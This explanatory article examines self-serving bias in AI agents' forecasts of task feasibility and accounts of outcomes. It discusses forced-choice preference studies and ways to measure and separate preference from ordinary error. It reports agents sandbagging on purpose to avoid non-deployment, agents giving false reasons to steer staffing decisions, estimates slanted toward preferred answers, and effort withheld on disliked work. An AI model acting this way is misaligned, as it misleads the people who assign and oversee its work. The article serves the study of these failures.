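# Self-serving bias in AI agents' reports on task feasibility and expected outcomes

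## What makes a report self-serving

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out multi-step work, such as reading files, running commands and editing code, without a person approving each step. People often ask an agent before a task whether it can do the work and how well it will go, and ask afterwards how it went. Self-serving bias is a tendency for these answers to err in favor of what the agent prefers or gains from. It matters because people often use the answers to decide which work to give the agent.

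Suppose a software team has one free coding agent and two jobs waiting, a refactoring (restructuring existing code without changing what it does) and a clean-up of several thousand customer records with duplicate names and inconsistent dates. The team lead asks the agent which job is more likely to succeed and will assign whichever it names. Over many jobs like these, the agent would get the refactoring right 50% of the time and the clean-up right 70% of the time, but it nearly always picks refactorings when it has a free choice. It tells the lead 75% for the refactoring and 65% for the clean-up, so it gets the refactoring.

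The lead has chosen the refactoring, which has a 50% chance of success, over the clean-up, which has a 70% chance, and will probably never find out. If the refactoring fails, that is only weak evidence that the forecast was inflated, since one in four jobs with an unbiased 75% forecast should fail. Nobody sees how the clean-up would have gone, either.

### From preference to account

The episode has seven successive stages: the agent's preference, its private estimate, its report, the task assignment, its effort, the result, and its account of the result. Most experiments on AI agents test only one or two of these stages.

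The agent's preference for refactorings does no damage on its own. An agent can strongly prefer one kind of work and still give accurate odds on everything, in which case the lead loses nothing by asking it.

The private estimate is the probability the agent arrives at before it tells anyone. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, give this a formal version, which they write P(IS), for "probability that I succeed":

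P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | I)

Here I stands for whatever information the estimator has when the question comes: the task description alone, say, or a half-finished attempt, or a completed piece of code. A preference can bend this number before a word reaches the lead. The agent might search longer for reasons why the clean-up could go wrong, or stop searching once the refactoring looks manageable. (Strictly, an experimenter who asks for P(IS) gets a report too, and a language model may hold no settled number until somebody asks. The nearest stand-in for a private estimate is the answer a model gives when nothing hangs on it.)

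The agent's report to the lead can differ from its own estimate. The agent can give a number it has reason to think is wrong. It can also mislead without saying anything false, by listing every risk of the clean-up and none of the risks of the refactoring.

The lead uses agents' reports to assign work, and how much an agent can gain from a slanted report depends a good deal on the question. If the lead asks which option will go better, an agent that prefers one can benefit from slanting its answer. It has much less to gain from slanting an estimate of how long a job it already has will take.

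An agent may also prefer to avoid effort. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the standard economic problem, called moral hazard, in which a worker cuts corners because the person delegating gets the benefit of the work but cannot see how hard the worker tries. The agent's control over its effort also interferes with any later check on its forecast. Suppose the lead ignores the agent's advice and assigns the clean-up anyway, and the agent works on it half-heartedly. Its success rate drops from 70% toward the 65% it predicted. Because the agent's preference reduced its effort, the forecast now looks well calibrated, meaning that the stated probability matches the actual success rate.

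The agent's leanings can affect what the lead counts as a success, even though the result would seem to be a plain fact about the code or the data, because the agent often chooses which tests to run and when to call the work finished. The account comes last, when the agent explains what happened. It can credit its own design when the refactoring works and blame the messy codebase when it doesn't. Accounts also affect the next round, because the lead will remember them when the next two jobs come in.

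### Feasibility, outcomes and private information

A feasibility report is an agent's statement of whether, or how probably, it or its team can complete a task. This covers both whether anyone could do the task with the available evidence and whether this agent could. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) separates the two questions with the example of an agent asked to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. The agent should report that the task is impossible, since no amount of skill would help. For an agent that wants to avoid cleaning up data, "this data is beyond repair" is also a more useful claim than "I would probably get it wrong", because it rules out the job for everyone instead of passing it to a colleague.

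*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) argues that current evaluations mainly reward agents for persisting and completing tasks, and seldom check whether an agent can recognise that a requirement is missing and stop. It proposes making tasks infeasible by removing something the solution depends on, then counting how often agents carry on anyway. Rewarding persistence pushes agents equally toward "yes, I can do it" on every task, so its effect is different from favouritism.

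An outcome report is an agent's statement of the results its work will produce or has produced, such as "This will cut page-load time by a third" or, at the end of the work, "all tests pass". It differs from a feasibility report, which is about whether the work gets done.

Private information is what the reporter knows about a task and the listener cannot check. The coding agent has read the repository and the lead has not. The lead could read the same files, but then there would be little point in delegating, so in practice what the agent learned from them stays private. The agent's leaning toward refactorings is even more private, because no file records it and the agent may not be able to report it accurately even if it tries.

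A report has a self-serving bias when it errs in the direction the reporter prefers or gains from, whether or not the error is deliberate. A single forecast is rarely enough to show either the error or its direction, so detecting the bias usually requires collecting many reports and checking which way they err.

The term "self-serving bias" comes from psychology, where it refers more narrowly to people's habit of taking credit for good outcomes and blaming circumstances for bad ones. In *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*, Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008) trace the usual name to a 1975 paper by Miller and Ross. They also describe a long dispute over whether the habit comes from motives or from ordinary information processing, which they regard as a false dichotomy. Economists have since extended the term to beliefs about how things will turn out, as Kogan, Schneider and Weber (2025)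 do in *Self-serving biases in beliefs about collective outcomes*. The economists' sense applies to an agent's early estimate of a task, and the psychologists' sense to its later account of the result.

### Four things that look alike from outside

When the lead sees that an agent made an overly optimistic forecast or did poor work on a task it disliked, at least four different processes could be the cause.

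General overconfidence means overestimating success by a similar amount on all tasks, whether or not the agent prefers them. If the agent had said 75% for the refactoring and 95% for the clean-up, both numbers would be 25 points too high. The lead would still have picked the right job, though she would have planned badly around it. This kind of overconfidence is common and large. Kaddour and colleagues had models review finished code patches on 100 real software-repair tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro put the average chance of success at 77% when the true rate was 22%. The reviewing agent had no preferred task to win, so a 55-point gap can appear without any task preference. General overconfidence is therefore the most likely explanation for a single inflated forecast.

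A preference-driven error is a mistake in an estimate that follows from what the estimator favours. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models how many spots there are on all living giraffes and requested the most accurate number possible. The user added that a bet with a friend would send money to a good cause if the estimate was below a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. In one run with a threshold of 40 million, the summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning starts at 54 million spots, moves to 48 million and 41 million, and settles on 36 million, with repeated assurances that the estimate is honest. Each step involves a defensible guess about spots per giraffe, but the guessing stopped once the estimate fell below the threshold.

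Deliberate misstatement occurs when the agent's report contradicts its own estimate, as when it puts the refactoring at 50% in its working notes and at 75% in its message to the lead. This is the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires evidence about the estimate as well as the report. A language model's chain of thought is imperfect evidence, since models do not always write down what drives their answers. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) therefore leaves intent out of its definition, under which an agent deceives if it systematically tries to make another agent believe something false, whatever its reasoning looks like. The paper's transcripts show why, since agents frequently acknowledged evidence against a claim they were about to make and then concluded that the claim was not false after all. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and it is hard to classify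 as either an honest error or a lie.

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability, or understating that ability. In the running case, the agent would botch the clean-up on purpose so that the lead stopped assigning it clean-ups. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model had the goal of advancing mathematics and learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. It scored lower than it did without that warning, and it wrote explicitly in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Sandbagging overlaps with deliberate misstatement when the agent only understates its ability. When it does the work badly, the deception happens at the effort link, and a forecast of failure comes true.

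These processes need different remedies. A lead can correct general overconfidence by subtracting a constant, once somebody has measured it. This doesn't correct a preference, because the two jobs stay in the wrong order. An instruction to be honest might stop a deliberate misstatement, but the giraffe case suggests that a model can claim to be honest throughout and still drift.

### What "prefer" means for a model

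None of this requires a model to enjoy refactoring. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose certain kinds of task over others, which they say lets them avoid the question of whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. They offer a model two tasks, record which one it picks, and then have it perform that task. Having to perform the task makes the preference revealed rather than stated. A model that only ranks tasks faces no consequence for its ranking, and humans' stated and revealed preferences often differ.

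Researchers can also look for preferences inside the network. MATS, a research and education programme in AI safety, lists a study in which a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) both predicts and steers a model's choices. This result suggests that something inside the model represents the preference and affects its choices, but it does not settle whether the model has feelings. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models strongly favour whatever they take to be themselves, and it also cautions that the findings "do not imply sentience, agency or free will".

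The thin definition risks circularity. If the only evidence that an agent prefers refactorings is that it overrates its chances on them, then saying that it overrates them because it prefers them explains nothing. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues ask models for their preferences in a separate conversation. In others, they infer a model's values from how well those values would explain its answers, and they warn that this can lead to mistaken attributions. Measuring the preference independently is a much stronger design.

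### Whose preference it is

A preference is the agent's own if it comes from training and nobody in the conversation asked for it. Betley and colleagues found that Claude models gave a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the investment was in OpenAI. The developer's interest may well explain that pattern. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that an AI inherits goals from different sources, some of them contradictory, and they think agents may internalise their provider's goals through training. For the person asking, an interest acquired this way has the same effect as any other preference of the agent's own.

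An agent can also serve its user's preference. Taraz and colleagues built a simulated company in which four employees had each delegated project staffing to a personal agent. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, had written in private messages that they would not work with a colleague called Bob after repeated harassment, but one of them had to. Their agents received only a broad instruction to handle the staffing and found the messages on their own. Of 140 agents running on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), 135 pursued their user's wish to avoid Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons, such as claiming that Alice was well suited to the other task when her own messages showed she was unprepared for it. From the project's point of view, these are biased reports about who can do what. But the bias favors the user, and it tells us little about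 what the model would choose for itself.

Finally, an experimenter can write an incentive into the instructions. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) gives each agent a choice between keeping a reward for local work and giving it up to uncover a hidden safety fact that helps a partner. Because the payoffs are explicit, it is possible to calculate exactly when uncovering the fact benefits the agent itself. However, a model may not adopt the incentive it is given. Claude Fable 5 understood the payoffs perfectly and still chose to uncover the fact in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so left it worse off.

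The distinction affects what an experiment can prove. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work typically told models to act in particular ways, so it is unclear whether the behaviour shows a preference or only skill at following instructions. The objection applies to the mathematics model above, whose prompt supplied both its goal and its reason to underperform. Slama and colleagues test whether a model's preferences influence its behaviour at all, which is a step before sandbagging, and they do not claim to have measured sandbagging itself.

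In an online discussion of *Value Leakage*, a commenter pointed out that a user who calls one cause good and another bad has more or less told the model which answer they would like. A model that shades its giraffe estimate might therefore be trying to please the user rather than following its own values. The team accepted this as a reasonable hypothesis for the estimation questions, but noted that the user had also asked for the most accurate figure. To separate the two explanations, the commenter proposed testing a user who hopes for an outcome the model plausibly disfavours, such as money for a rival laboratory, and seeing which way the estimate moves.

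## Which tasks AI agents prefer

Apart from a model's own reports, the usual evidence of its preferences is what it picks when given a choice, without being asked for a forecast. Most experiments on task preferences measure only these choices. A few also measure effort, but none of the experiments below compares a model's forecast of its success on the tasks it chose with its actual results. Preferences among charities or companies can affect a model's advice, but they are separate from preferences among tasks.

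### Turning choices into scores

Wang and colleagues use the standard method, forced choice, in which a model picks one of two tasks and then has to start on it. The researcher turns several hundred of these choices into one score per task, even though most pairs of tasks are never compared directly.

The Bradley-Terry model does this. It assumes that every task has a score and that the chance of one task beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. On the Elo scale familiar from chess, the formula is:

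P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(S_A − S_B)/400))

S_A and S_B are the two scores, and the fitting procedure finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose the coding agent from the running example has a score of 100 for refactorings and −100 for clean-ups. The difference is 200, so the exponent is −0.5. Since 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, the agent should pick the refactoring 1/1.32 of the time, or 76%. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 400 gives 91%, and a difference of 600 gives 97%. Wang and colleagues also penalise extreme scores slightly, because a task that won every comparison would otherwise have an infinite score.

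The order of the options also affects models' choices, and some models favour whichever task comes first (or second) almost regardless of what it is. To correct for this, the researchers randomise the order and add a term, α, to the score of the option in first place. Suppose α is 200 for the coding agent. When the refactoring comes first, the effective difference in scores is 400 and the agent picks it 91% of the time. When it comes second, the effective difference is zero and the agent picks it 50% of the time. Always listing the refactoring first would therefore badly overstate the preference. Averaging the two orders gives about 70%, which is closer but still understates the 200-point difference. Fitting α together with the scores recovers the correct difference.

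The biases in real models are often larger than in this example. On occupational tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had an α of 964, or odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first of two tasks that it otherwise scored equally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second option by 639 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option on one set of tasks and the first on another. Models that reason before answering had much smaller biases, averaging about 100 points, compared with 230 to 417 for models that do not. The correction is approximate because it uses a single α, as if the position bias were equally strong for every pair. Nobody applies it in ordinary use, so a team lead who asks an agent to choose between two jobs gets an answer that mixes the agent's preference with its position bias.

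### What twenty models chose

Wang and colleagues ran three forced-choice experiments on 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

One experiment tested whether models avoid tedious work. On each trial, a model chose between a short batch of a task and a batch twice as long. The tedious tasks were converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The creative tasks were crossword clues, one-sentence metaphors and joke expansions of real acronyms. Most of the choices ranged from 5 items versus 10 to 80 versus 160. A model might choose the short batch because it is less work, so the researchers compared how often it did so on tedious and creative tasks with the same output length. Most models chose the short batch more often when the task was tedious.

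This gap grew with capability, as measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark results. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though with so few models the second figure could be chance (p = 0.10). The more capable reasoning models avoided long tedious batches and sought out long creative ones.

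For the experiment on questions, the researchers first let every model choose what to write about. A labelling model classed 336 of the 400 essays as contemplative, and memory was the most common subject. The labelling model then wrote questions that might have prompted such essays, in the casual style of the question-and-answer site Quora. For instance, it turned an essay on fungi into a question about what makes fungi so special. The researchers called these 20 questions "leisure" and mixed them with 180 real Quora questions in nine categories. Each model made 900 choices between questions from different categories and answered the ones it picked.

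Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions, often by hundreds of points. Requests to explain a concept and requests for troubleshooting came next. All 20 models gave strongly negative scores to requests for recommendations and ethical judgments. A model's highest and lowest categories were typically more than 600 points apart.

The researchers also estimated the effect of each feature of a question while holding the others constant. High potential for a helpful answer raised a question's score by 204 points, and high risk of harm lowered it by 120. A high chance that the asker would find the honest answer unwelcome lowered it by 310, so a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions, one with a high chance and one with a low chance, would pick the first only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", because the model avoids the subject instead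 of flattering the asker. The exact sizes depend on the models' own labels for the questions, and the models agreed only moderately on those labels.

Covert sycophancy matters for feasibility reports because people often ask about feasibility when they already hope for a yes. A lead who asks whether her favourite project can meet its deadline, for example, may not welcome the honest answer. The models in the experiment avoided awkward questions by answering different ones, but an agent questioned by its lead has to reply. Their avoidance makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that models would slant an answer they had to give.

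In the occupational experiment, Wang and colleagues drew 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work assignments. They told each model that it would receive one of two tasks and that "we'd like to know which one you'd prefer". Tasks from professional, scientific and technical services scored highest. Real estate, retail, and finance and insurance had negative scores, and manufacturing and health care were near zero. To save money, the researchers cut off every reply after 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so no model completed a task. The models had no information about this limit when they chose.

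Models' preferences were less similar for occupational tasks than for questions. The median rank correlation between two models' scores, where 1 means an identical ordering, was 0.79 for question categories and 0.53 for occupational sectors, and some pairs of models had almost no agreement on sectors. Their preferences diverged further when the researchers gave them free time, a terminal and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Agreement was therefore weakest in the settings most like agent work, so a lead who knows one agent's preferences should not assume that another agent shares them.

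More capable models also had more coherent preferences. An incoherent agent might pick refactoring over clean-up, clean-up over writing documentation, and documentation over refactoring. On questions, such cycles became rarer as capability rose (a correlation of −0.67), and preferences became stronger. The evidence on occupational tasks is weaker. When the researchers left out models with a strong position bias, the correlation between capability and cycles fell to −0.25 across 13 models, which is indistinguishable from zero. They regard the unfiltered figures as more representative because a model that contradicts itself is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but the cause matters for self-serving bias. A model that always takes the first option doesn't prefer any kind of task, so it would have no preferred tasks to favor in its reports.

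### Anthropic's tests of its own models

Anthropic also measures its models' task preferences and publishes the results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests when it is released. The results for Claude Mythos Preview are in a chapter on model welfare, which covers whether a model might have interests that deserve consideration. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of that part of the card, Anthropic had its models choose between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 3,600 synthetic tasks. Across models, a task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted whether a model chose it.

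Mythos Preview's choices correlated with task difficulty (roughly 0.4 to 0.6) more strongly than those of any other model in the comparison. It was also the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks involving complexity and autonomous exploration. Its favourite tasks included high-stakes ethical dilemmas, questions about AI introspection and the invention of fictional worlds. Its least preferred were schemes for revenge or harassment, requests for sabotage or hacking, and propaganda.

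The preference for ethical dilemmas seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that all 20 models they tested avoided requests for ethical judgment. The two findings may be compatible, since a grand dilemma written for a test differs from a Quora user's request for a verdict. If so, "ethics" is too broad a category to predict what a model will choose, and the same could be true of "refactoring".

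The preference for difficulty matters more directly for delegation, because an agent that prefers hard tasks and slants its reports toward what it prefers will steer its lead toward the tasks most likely to fail. Mythos Preview also gave up some benefit to the user for things it wanted. It chose an intervention for its own welfare, such as being able to form lasting relationships, over a small gain in helpfulness 83% of the time, but over a small gain in harmlessness only 12% of the time. These tests cover a single developer's models, as Wang and colleagues point out, and none involved a report about feasibility.

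### Reported motivation, choice and effort

Researchers can also measure a model's preferences by asking about them. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 small tasks. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all much weaker than the best current ones. Their ratings were fairly consistent across sessions, with an average correlation of 0.88. They tended to rate coding tasks high, and they rated counting from one to a billion low.

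The researchers then gave the models 1,500 pairs of tasks in separate sessions and told them to choose one task from each pair and carry it out, but stopped the output just after the choice. Models were more likely to choose the task they had rated higher, and when a model picked the same task on both of two attempts, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average. The relationship was weak, with the chosen task rated higher in only about 58% of cases, ranging from 49% for GPT-4o Mini to 66% for GPT-4o, though tied ratings probably lower these figures. A model's stated preferences are therefore a poor substitute for observing its choices.

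Nahum and colleagues also tested whether the models' preferences were linked to their effort. In separate sessions, the models performed every task and GPT-4o graded the results. Motivation ratings given before the work correlated with the grades for effort at 0.31 and for overall performance at 0.33. Ratings given after the work correlated more strongly, at 0.44 and 0.41, but by then the model could see its own answer and may simply have been judging that answer.

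Even the earlier correlations are hard to interpret, because the task list included 169 tasks that require a physical body and 70 that a model ought to refuse. A model that gives these tasks low ratings and then fails to do them will produce a correlation between motivation and performance without holding back any effort. Wang and colleagues also cite a different kind of test, in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' performance by offering them outcomes they preferred. This had no reliable effect.

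### How stable the choices are

A single added sentence can greatly change which task a model chooses. Nahum and colleagues gave models pairs of tasks and put a sentence in front of one task in each pair. Without the sentence, models picked the designated task 50% of the time, as expected. A promise of a $1,000 reward raised this to 81% on average, and a threat of punishment raised it to 62%. The largest effect came from a sentence that called the task "likely too difficult for you" and the effort pointless, which lowered the rate to 12.5%. Llama 3.1 8B picked the task only 0.7% of the time after reading that sentence.

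This last result is about feasibility as well as framing, since the added sentence is a claim that the task is beyond the model. Such claims also reduced the models' effort and the quality of their work when they did the task anyway. If the coding agent's predecessor left a note in the repository that the customer records were beyond repair, the note could make the agent less willing to do the clean-up, and make it do the work badly if it went ahead.

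AI agents' preferences also depend on who benefits from the work. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, 60 creative and tedious tasks in versions that differed only in the beneficiary: a user who needed the result, a third party, the model itself, or nobody. They ran every pair in both orders and controlled for tedium when fitting the scores. The model preferred helping the user over helping a third party by 1.57 points, over serving its own interest by 2.82, and over doing work that nobody would read by 2.94. These points are on a different scale from Elo. If they are read as log-odds, as Bradley-Terry scores usually are, a gap of 1.57 means the model would choose the user's task about 83% of the time, and a gap of 2.94 means about 95%.

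This finding complicates the leisure result from Wang and colleagues. Their leisure questions still seemed to come from a person who wanted an answer, so a model could pick a subject it would have chosen for itself and also help somebody. Qwen3-32B's choices suggest that models would have found those questions much less attractive if no person had seemed to be asking.

Kumar and colleagues also found that training can shift these preferences. They fine-tuned copies of the model on invented news articles, reports and forum threads that described the users of AI assistants as mostly exploitative. The copies' preference for helping the user over a third party nearly vanished, falling from 1.57 to 0.15. The documents contained no instructions about which tasks to prefer. The pattern was less clear when they repeated the work with another model, OLMo.

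Results also vary with the answer format. A model can refuse to choose between two tasks it dislikes if it may reply in free text, but not if it has to fill in a fixed form. The two formats therefore yield different evidence about disliked tasks, which matter most for studying avoidance.

Researchers disagree about how coherent and stable these preferences are. Wang and colleagues describe the preferences they found as strong, consistent and stable. They cite earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues, in which stated preferences also became more coherent as models became more capable, and concurrent work by Yamin and colleagues, who found only moderate coherence in revealed preferences. Part of the disagreement is over what must stay the same for a preference to count as stable. The broad ordering of question types is similar across 20 models, which would be very unlikely if the choices were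 random, but adding one sentence can flip the choice within a given pair. A lead who wants to know whether her agent's forecasts favour refactorings would have to measure its preference in the wording and setting she uses, since a score from another test may not carry over.

### Preference or competence

A model might choose a task simply because it does that task well. If so, its choices would be useful to the lead, and a higher forecast for the preferred task would often be correct.

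Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In Wang and colleagues' data, models with higher coding scores tended to have a stronger preference for software-development tasks (a correlation of 0.47). Nahum and colleagues had models rate tasks on interest, challenge, value, mastery and fear. Self-rated mastery correlated with overall motivation at 0.78. A statistical analysis grouped the five ratings into a "want" factor and an "able" factor, but the two factors correlated at 0.66, so models usually said they could do the tasks they rated as appealing.

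Competence could also explain tedium aversion. A model that converts 160 temperatures without showing its working could get any of them wrong, while a metaphor can hardly be incorrect. Wang and colleagues held the length of the output constant but not the chance of error, so a model that was only trying to avoid mistakes could make the same choices. The evidence against this explanation is that more capable models avoided long lists more, though they should make fewer mistakes on them.

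Other results are difficult to explain by competence. Promised rewards and different beneficiaries changed which tasks models chose, though neither makes a model better at a task. Mythos Preview preferred harder tasks, although a task that a judge rates as difficult may still be well within its abilities. The models that Nahum and colleagues tested reported high motivation for volunteering at an animal shelter, which they cannot do. Overall, the models' motivation ratings correlated with what people expected would motivate a human (0.47), which suggests that the models partly reproduce how people write about work.

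Competence probably explains some of models' task choices but leaves much unexplained. To test this directly, researchers could have a model do both tasks in every pair, then score the results against a reliable standard and check whether the model did better on the tasks it picked. Wang and colleagues did not compare the quality of the work on chosen and rejected tasks. Nahum and colleagues came closer, because their models performed every task, but another model graded the work on a seven-point scale, which is a rough measure of success. Even if a model usually prefers tasks it is better at, its preference can be misleading in a particular case. The coding agent may be good at refactoring in general and still pick a refactoring with a 50% chance of success over a clean-up with a 70% chance.

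## How to separate preference from ordinary error

An agent that prefers refactorings does not necessarily overrate its chances on them. To find out whether it does, a researcher needs the agent's forecasts and its real results on both the tasks it likes and the tasks it doesn't. The preference gap combines these four numbers:

preference gap = (F_P − S_P) − (F_D − S_D)

F_P is the average chance of success the agent states for preferred tasks, and S_P is the share of those tasks it completes. F_D and S_D are the same figures for dispreferred tasks. The agent's overestimate is F_P − S_P for preferred tasks and F_D − S_D for dispreferred tasks. Subtracting the second from the first gives how much more the agent overestimates its success on tasks it prefers.

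Suppose an agent predicts an 80% chance of success on tasks it prefers and 55% on tasks it would rather avoid, and it succeeds on 60% of both. Its predictions are 20 points too high on the first group and 5 points too low on the second, so the gap between its errors is 20 − (−5) = 25 points. A second agent predicts 80% on every task and also succeeds on 60% of both groups. Its predictions are 20 points too high on each, so its gap is zero, although its average absolute error is larger (20 points against 12.5).

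The team lead never sees the gap directly. She sees the difference between two forecasts, which the formula splits into two parts:

F_P − F_D = (S_P − S_D) + preference gap

A gap of 25 points makes the preferred job look 25 points better than it is, relative to the other job. This changes the lead's decision only when the other job is actually better by less than 25 points. In the running case, the clean-up was better by 20 points and the agent's gap was 30, so the refactoring looked better by 10.

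Measuring a gap takes many tasks, because each task yields only a success or a failure. With 25 tasks of each kind and a success rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 27 points, which is more than the gap in the example. With 100 of each kind, the margin is about 14 points, and with 200 it is about 10.

Even a well-measured gap doesn't prove that the preference caused it. Differences in difficulty or effort, and the agent's own choice of tasks, can create or hide a gap.

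### Difficulty

People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in tests of 11 language models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. In one test, a model was given a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at death, and stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US actuarial tables gave the true probability. Narrowing the range made the question harder without changing anything else about it.

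For the hard 1-year questions, the models stated 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%. For the easy 20-year questions, they stated 80.5% when the true figure was 92.0%. If the hard questions had been an agent's preferred tasks and the easy ones its dispreferred tasks, the formula would have given a preference gap of 36 points, although the test had nothing to do with preference.

Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it moves less than accuracy does when a task gets harder. Between the two extremes of their test, the true probability rose by 82.4 points and the stated one by 46.3, or 0.56 points for every point. Call this rate r. If an agent's forecasts have no other fault, then F_P − F_D = r(S_P − S_D), and putting this into the formula for the gap gives:

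preference gap = (1 − r)(S_D − S_P)

An agent with r = 0.56 whose success rate is 50 points lower on the tasks it likes would have a gap of 22 points even with no motive. If an agent gives the same forecast for every task, r is zero and the gap equals the whole difference in difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro came close to this when Kaddour and colleagues asked it for forecasts before it started work, since its forecasts averaged 99%.

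If agents overestimate their success on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, this ordinary error can look like self-serving bias in an agent that prefers hard tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, leans toward harder tasks. In an agent that prefers easy tasks, the same error makes forecasts for the work it likes too low, which can cancel a real bias and leave little measured gap between preferred and other tasks.

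The size of the hard-easy effect varies between models. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy for 12 models on a standard and a hard set of tasks, and every model's confidence was higher relative to its accuracy on the hard set. The GPT model's confidence went from 11 points too high to 37 points too high, and the Claude model's went from 3 points too low to 20 points too high. In the age-at-death test, overconfidence rose by 0.17 points per point of difficulty in models that reason before answering and by 0.73 in models that don't. Most current agents reason before answering, so the effect may be smaller in them, but a researcher can't assume it is absent.

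### Effort

Low effort on dispreferred tasks also distorts the gap. It can make a low forecast look accurate, so it tends to hide a bias, whereas a liking for hard tasks tends to look like one. Suppose the first invented agent could complete 75% of the dispreferred tasks if it tried as hard as it does on the others, but it tries less and completes 60%. Its forecast of 55% looks only 5 points too low, but it is 20 points below what the agent could have achieved. Measured against achievable success, the gap is 40 points instead of 25.

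It isn't clear how often models hold back in this way. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. The model had earlier ranked that outcome either high or low. Language model judges, which were not told which piece was which, preferred the one written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The judges could detect extra effort, because they preferred pieces written under a direct appeal to do well 76.8% of the time. When the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, the piece won only 40.5% of comparisons with a version that had no sponsor.

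Zhou and Ackerman's null result is reassuring but narrow. They varied the reward and kept the task the same, so a model might still put less effort into work it finds tedious. They also judged short pieces of writing, while an agent on a long job can stop early. Betley and colleagues found that how long models persisted in an agentic task depended on who would receive the donation their work earned.

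### Selection

When an agent attempts only the tasks it chose, as in the forced-choice experiments of Wang and colleagues, there is no data for S_D. A lead's records of her agent's work have the same gap if the agent had any say in its assignments.

Selection can also make an agent's estimates higher for the jobs it chooses than for those it rejects, even when it has no preference. Suppose two jobs each have a true 60% chance of success, and the agent's estimate of each is independently off by 10 points, up or down at random. If the agent picks the job with the higher estimate, that estimate will be 70% three times out of four and 50% the rest of the time, or 65% on average. The estimate for the rejected job will average 55%. A researcher who defined "preferred" as "chosen" would therefore find a 10-point gap, although the agent has no favourite kind of work. Economists call this the winner's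 curse, because bidders at auctions tend to win the items they have overvalued most.

Error can also produce a preference for a whole kind of task. An agent might like refactorings because it overrates its skill at them. The resulting gap would mislead the lead as badly as one caused by preference, but making the agent indifferent to refactorings would not remove it.

### What each design can show

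The most direct way to avoid selection bias is to have the agent attempt every task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks and, separately, had them attempt every task. They turned off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, because otherwise a model could solve a short task before stating its forecast. In another of their experiments, models could accept or decline paid coding contracts and worked only on those they accepted. The scoring still covers declined contracts, because it depends on whether the model is able to solve the task.

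The forecast also has to be kept from affecting the agent's work. Otherwise, a low forecast could lead the agent to try less hard. *Agentic Self-Awareness* collects the stated probability with a separate read-only probe, so it doesn't influence how the agent acts or when it stops. Forced attempts provide a value for S_D, but they can't show whether the agent tried, and they don't control for task difficulty.

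Matching on difficulty pairs each preferred task with an equally hard dispreferred one, so S_D − S_P is zero, as is the part of the gap that comes from the hard-easy effect. But difficulty is hard to measure. The agent's own ratings are unreliable. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, found that models could identify the very hardest tasks, but that below those their sense of difficulty barely tracked their success. Human ratings are unreliable too, since tasks that are hard for people can be easy for models. The agent's own success rate depends on effort as well as difficulty. If the agent tries less hard on clean-ups, then a clean-up it completes 60% of the time is easier than a refactoring it completes 60% of the time.

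The success rates of several other models are probably the best available measure of a task's difficulty, although those models may dislike the same tasks. Matching tasks by difficulty also can't remove a misjudgment specific to one kind of task. Refactorings, for example, might look simpler than they are to any reader, regardless of preference.

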